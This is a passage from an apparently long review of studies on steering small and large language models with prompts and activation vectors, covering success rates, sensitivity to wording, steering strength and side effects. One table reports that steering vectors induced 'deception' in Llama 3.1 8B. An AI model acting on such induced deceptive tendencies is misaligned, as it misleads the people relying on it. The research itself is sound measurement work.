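Base models aren't generally resistant to vectors, however. The Qwen3 models in the audit were base models, and the 0.6B model still passed the strict test for 17 of 24 concepts. A model can learn to talk about Paris from ordinary text, but it may rarely have seen the format a tool call requires. Qwen3 base models also vary in how well they respond to tool vectors, in a way that neither their size nor the label "base model" would have predicted. In a test with 30 pairs and a looser check of the name, the 1.7B base model succeeded 77% of the time and the 8B only 10%, although the tuned versions reached 87% and 100%, respectively.

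### Switching the output language

Steering the language of a reply is a more demanding test than steering a tool's name, because the whole reply has to change. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models from 1B to 27B between English and Chinese. Only the 1B Llama and a 12B Gemma model are described as instruction-tuned. To find a direction for each layer, Srivastav recorded the hidden states for at least 10,000 translated sentence pairs and looked for the main direction of variation that best separated the two languages. The method doesn't train the model, but it uses a lot of example text for something that some would call zero-shot.

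The direction worked in models of every size. At a late layer of Qwen3.5 2B, it raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from almost nothing to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering toward English lowered the share from 89.0% to 0.3%. The four models between 8B and 12B also switched languages completely, both ways, at some layer and strength.

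Srivastav then counted how often steering succeeded over all the layers and strengths tried. A reply had to score at least 0.8 out of 1 for the target language without becoming repetitive:

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.6% | 82.5% |
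| Gemma 4 12B | 20.9% | 34.5% |

These percentages are low because they include many settings nobody would use. They indicate how easy it is to find a setting that works, and they aren't consistently higher for larger models. The 2B Qwen model had the highest percentage for switching to Chinese and the 9B Qwen model had the lowest, but the 9B model had a higher percentage than the 2B for switching to English. The direction of the switch mattered more than size, since English was the easier target for all six models.

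This is compatible with the earlier result from Stolfo and colleagues, whose vectors got Gemma 2 2B to write in fewer languages than the 9B model. Model size may limit which languages a vector can get a model to write in, without affecting how well the vector works for a language the model already writes fluently.

An ordinary instruction was a strong alternative to steering, even for the 2B model. Asking for Chinese worked 83% of the time, steering worked 90% of the time, and combining them worked 95% of the time. For English, the instruction and the vector each worked every time.

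Even when steering switches the language completely, it can change the answer. One Chinese prompt described the Nobel committee's attempts to reach Bob Dylan about his 2016 prize. The unsteered 2B model answered in Chinese that Dylan had won. With the steering that almost eliminated Chinese characters, it answered in fluent English that Dylan never won the prize.

Srivastav also gave the 2B model 200 multiple-choice science questions in English. It got 92.0% right without steering. When the prompt asked for Chinese, accuracy was 85.5%, and 70.5% of the replies contained reasoning in Chinese. Moderate steering raised that share to 98.0% and lowered accuracy to 80.5%, mainly because some replies no longer gave an answer in a valid format. With strong steering, every reply contained Chinese, but none contained a valid answer.

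## How steady the control is across requests, strengths and side effects

Most of the scores so far are averages, and a success rate of 80% could come from a steady model or a patchy one, as the two chatbots in the first section showed. The averages also tend to come from a single wording of each request and, for steering vectors, from the strength that worked best. Real users word requests in many ways, and a developer has to find the right strength first.

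### Ten versions of the same request

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail. For a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, one variant replaces "blog post" with "blog-style article", another adds a request for a blank line between paragraphs, and a third changes the length to around 450 words.

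The table shows how often four instruction-tuned models passed the original prompt, how often they passed it together with all three variants of one kind, and how often they passed all ten versions:

| Model | Original | With rewordings | With extra requirements | With changed details | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
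| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |

Of the original prompts that the 0.6B model passed, it passed all nine variants for only 38%. The figure was 77% for Llama 3.3 70B and 82% for GPT-5. The models may have trained on IFEval's original prompts, which would make those prompts unusually easy and explain some of the drop.

The 0.6B model's successes are concentrated on certain requests. It passed all ten versions of a request 22.2% of the time. If it had an independent 58% chance of passing each version, it would do so only 0.4% of the time.

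Models that succeed less often also seem to succeed less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial model in its day, had about the same accuracy as Qwen3 0.6B on the original prompts and was only slightly more consistent across the variants. But the link isn't perfect, since Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on passing all ten versions.

Dong and colleagues varied the word limit for Qwen3 8B in steps of ten and found that a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many more of the prompts.

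### Does wording matter less in larger models?

A comparison within one family suggests that it does. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, asked instruction-tuned Qwen3 models whether passages answered a search query, using ten wordings of the instruction. The models' probabilities for "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" determined the order of the passages, which Choi scored from 0 to 1:

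| Model | Worst wording | Best wording | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.568 | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.013 |

The 1.7B model did worst with the shortest instruction, which asked whether the passage answered the query. A longer version of the same question doubled the model's score to 0.415. The same change raised the 8B model's score only from 0.702 to 0.719.

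After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with one fixed instruction, the 1.7B model's standard deviation across the ten other wordings fell to about 0.03, roughly that of the 4B model without fine-tuning. This suggests that a small model doesn't have to be so sensitive to wording, although the fine-tuned model was no longer zero-shot and the task was judging relevance, not steering.

In the older Llama 2 chat models, by contrast, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 at 7B to 0.156 at 70B. The 70B model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites these results from Cao and colleagues (2024).

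One way to reconcile these results is that wording may matter most when a model can only just follow an instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on instructions that conflict with answering a question in the usual way. A high accuracy here is bad, because it means the model ignored the instruction and answered as usual. The table shows the average accuracy and the standard deviation over three wordings:

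| Instruction-tuned model | Reading comprehension | Science questions (ARC) | Science questions (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 80.6 ± 0.2 | 76.6 ± 2.8 | 65.0 ± 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 74.9 ± 11.5 | 34.7 ± 25.7 | 29.3 ± 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3 ± 2.6 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.7 ± 0.2 |

The 2B model mostly ignored the instruction however it was worded, and the 27B model almost always followed it. Only the 4B model's behavior depended heavily on the wording. A small spread therefore indicates reliable control only if the model also usually follows the instruction. The larger spread in Llama 2 70B could mean that it had started to follow instructions that the 7B model usually failed to follow, but the standard deviations alone can't confirm this.

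Using one good wording everywhere isn't enough. Sadrieh tested four models from two families and found that a wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variation came from how each wording interacted with each example.

A prompt tested on a large model may also fail in different places on a small one. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), replacing a word with a synonym changed the hidden states of smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models more when the word was in the second half of the prompt. In larger models of the same families, replacing one in the first half had more effect.

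### Methods that work in some models and not in others

Steering vectors avoid some of the dependence on wording, but their effects are uneven in other ways. Da Silva and colleagues tested two kinds of vector that replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector combines the outputs of selected attention units and is added to the hidden state. A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the hidden state for a new question. The tests covered up to 36 base and instruction-tuned models, from 1.5B to 70B parameters, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word.

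The researchers compared each model's accuracy using the vector with its own accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. These are the percentages of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered more than a given share of that accuracy:

| Method | More than 50% | More than 75% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% |
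| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of combinations. Their success followed almost no pattern by model or size, and they worked especially badly in Gemma 2 27B. Task vectors were steadier in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven models of 13B or more. This is some evidence that size matters, but the models come from many families with different training.

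Instruction tuning didn't have a consistent effect either. It improved the average results of function vectors and worsened those of task vectors.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favoring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models from 6.9B to 72B, with six examples in the prompt. On a test of truthful answers, it clearly helped only the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 from 39% to 37% at 7B and from 44% to 39% at 72B. In most of the models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose at the same layer, so comparing layers didn't help distinguish them. None of these models is small enough for a phone, so the test doesn't show whether DoLa would work better or worse in a model that is.

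### Properties that a vector can't supply

Success also depends on the property. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to produce 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B with average-difference vectors and with a prompt that assigned the model a role. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behavior | Example | Vector | Prompt |
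|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply detailed knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. But the ranking isn't fully stable. When they searched over steering strengths, personas peaked higher than personality traits.

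The scores also don't measure the quality of the rest of the reply. Across all trials, steering lowered coherence to 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting. The distance between the vector's positive and negative examples had a correlation close to zero with success, so it couldn't predict which behaviors steering would work on.

The study covers only one model size, so we don't know whether small models can express fewer of these behaviors. A smaller model with less information about Marie Curie would presumably imitate her less well with either method, but more because of the missing information than because of weaker control.

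Steering vectors also depend somewhat on wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that they can work less well when the prompt differs from those used to build them.

### Finding a strength that works

Someone still has to choose the strength for each vector. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided the results of steering into three kinds. Suppose a vector is meant to add emojis to the answer to "What is machine learning?" If steering is too weak, the model answers normally, without emojis. If it is too strong, the reply is almost all emojis. Steering succeeds only if the reply contains emojis and still answers the question.

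As the strength increases, the first kind of failure becomes rarer and the second more common, so the success rate rises to a peak and then falls.

The researchers measured this in three small instruction-tuned models, with 150 properties and 50 requests. They left out cases where the unsteered reply already had the property. These are the success rates for average-difference vectors, averaged over 45 strengths:

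| Model | All properties | Format, such as emojis | Discourse, such as asking a question | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The rates are low partly because they include steering strengths nobody would choose. They are still useful for comparing properties, and format was the hardest to control in all three models. The differences between the models don't show an effect of size, because each model belongs to a different family.

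The right strength varied a lot between properties and somewhat less between requests. It also varied between models. With vectors taken from a classifier trained to recognize the property, the 3B Llama model needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the Qwen and Gemma models needed. A developer who copied the setting from either of them would steer the Llama model far too strongly. The Qwen3 audit showed that strengths aren't directly comparable between models, so this difference doesn't mean that the Llama model's usable range was narrower in relative terms.

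Finding the setting takes a lot of computation. Testing 45 strengths on 50 requests means generating and grading 2,250 replies for one property in one model. Function vectors also took Da Silva and colleagues a long time. For models under 13B, each task needed about 40 minutes of computing to build the vector and another hour and a half to search the settings. A company that supports five small models would have to repeat the search for each, and possibly again whenever it updates one.

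Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from hidden states during the first few tokens, so a search could abandon bad strengths without generating full replies. The classifier scored about 0.7 out of 1 on properties outside its training data, and it helped them find nearly optimal strengths with much less computation. However, training it requires generating and labeling many steered replies first.

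### What happens as the strength increases

Summarization gives a clearer view of the usable range because readers can check a summary against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the summaries of 13 models from 0.6B to 70B in the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They built average-difference vectors from about 100 pairs of texts for sentiment, reading level and toxicity, and from topic descriptions for topical focus.

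To check their automatic measures, they had another model grade 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The vector in this test was meant to make the language simpler:

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

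A strength of 0.5 achieved the full effect on simplicity with almost no side effects. Tripling it to 1.5 made the text no simpler but clearly less fluent. Someone who measured only simplicity could easily have missed the loss of fluency and chosen 1.5.

The damage began with the models inventing facts that fitted the property. They then started repeating words associated with it. For example, one news article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights above Ukraine. Steered toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B reversed the story in its summary, writing that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers.

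Braun and colleagues counted how many of 25 summaries per setting contradicted their source. Steering sentiment at strength 1.5 in either direction raised the count from 4 to 9 or 10 in the 1B model, and from 1 to 3 or 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The sample is small, and the count rose by a larger factor in the 8B model, but more than a third of the 1B model's steered summaries contradicted their source.

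Larger models probably have a wider range of usable steering strengths. Across the three families, they kept their quality at strengths that badly damaged smaller models. This could be because the same strength is a weaker push in a larger model, but a weaker push should also have less effect on the steered property, and Braun and colleagues found that control became stronger with size.

### Combining a moderate vector with a prompt

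Combining a moderate vector with a written instruction gave the best balance between effect and damage. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with an instruction changed sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. Combining the two at high strengths increased the damage as well as the effect, so the benefit comes from using a weaker vector.

Steering had an advantage in small models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.2 1B's summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08. Asking for a positive summary raised it to 0.27, and a vector at strength 1 raised it to 0.20. At strength 2, the vector raised it to 0.79, but quality suffered. In larger models, prompting and steering gave about equally strong control, because prompting improved more with size. This agrees with the AxBench results on Gemma 2, although prompting already beat steering there at 2B, perhaps because many of AxBench's concepts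 are narrower than sentiment.

### The same amount of steering does more damage at 8B than at 70B

A fairer test of side effects compares models in which steering had about the same effect. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, steered using Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that needs only a description such as "be funny". The tool generates contrasting examples, finds internal features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features. The features come from a dictionary trained beforehand.

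The models answered 171 exam questions with their reasoning while trying to show one of 14 behaviors. A judge model scored behavior and coherence, with 5 as the best score:

| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
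| 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer raised the behavior score by about half a point in both models. Coherence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy by 18 percentage points in the 8B model, compared with 1.1 points and 12 percentage points in the 70B model. Since the intended effect was about equal, weaker steering in the larger model can't easily explain its smaller losses. However, the two models belong to different Llama releases, and the 8B model is larger than most phones can run.

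Prompting did no measurable damage at either size, but it changed the average behavior very little, partly because answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical. The unsteered answers did lack humor, and Auto Steer had a strong effect on this trait in the 8B model, but the steered answers had a coherence of 1.4 and 32% were correct.

Another problem, which the averages don't show, is that a method usually either worked completely or didn't work at all. Most behavior scores were close to 1 or 5 at both model sizes.

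Adding a prompt to Auto Steer only partly restored the 8B model's coherence. This is consistent with the summarization study, where combining a prompt with steering worked best with a moderate vector, because Auto Steer's strong edits stayed in place when the prompt was added.

### Prompting changes things nobody asked for

Prompting has side effects too, but they are easy to miss because the text stays fluent. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned models by asking them to rewrite texts with changes such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". It measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length with fixed formulas, each scaled from 0 to 1.

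Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.3 and formality to stay the same, but the rewrite raises both by 0.2. The researchers separate two errors:

miscalibration = (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

side effects = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71

The first is the share of the requested change that is missing or, if the model overshoots, the share by which it exceeds the request. The second is the unrequested change divided by the total change, so 0 is perfect and 1 means the rewrite changed only the wrong things.

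Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in Llama 3.1 70B, but side effects hardly improved with size. The best Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, still had a median side effect of 0.718, about the same as in the example. The pattern was similar in the other families, including Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B.

When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal as well. The two often go together in ordinary writing, so the model may have learned them as one change. Telling models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, which shows that the models could produce better rewrites. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the measured error worked about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, at least with two properties, but side effects remained.

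A larger model therefore doesn't help much with this kind of reliability. A company that asks for simpler replies may get more casual ones from either a 4B or a 70B model.

### Lower success, uneven success or a narrower range?

With prompting, the main problem with small models is that they succeed less often. Their results also vary more, but much of that seems to follow from the lower success rate, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's results varied nearly as much as Qwen3 0.6B's at a similar accuracy. A model that can only just follow an instruction is more sensitive to its wording.

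Generating several replies and rejecting the bad ones can partly fix this unevenness in a 4B model. When Dong and colleagues did this, Qwen3 4B passed all ten versions more often than Llama 3.3 70B did with single replies. Many of its failures were therefore on requests it could meet in another attempt. The method needs a way to recognize bad replies, so it suits requests for a word limit better than requests for a friendly tone.

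For steering vectors, the evidence better supports the explanation that small models have a narrower range of usable strengths. At the right strength, they can show the target property about as often as large models, but the same amount of control tends to damage their text more. The evidence for models below 4B comes mainly from the summarization study, and none of these studies measured the width of the usable range at each size within a model family.

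It is still unclear whether vectors also work less evenly across requests in small models. Fan and colleagues tested only small models, and Tan and colleagues found that many inputs moved in the wrong direction in 7B and 14B models. To answer the question, a study would need to steer the same requests in several sizes of one model family, using the best strength for each, and count how many requests fail every time.
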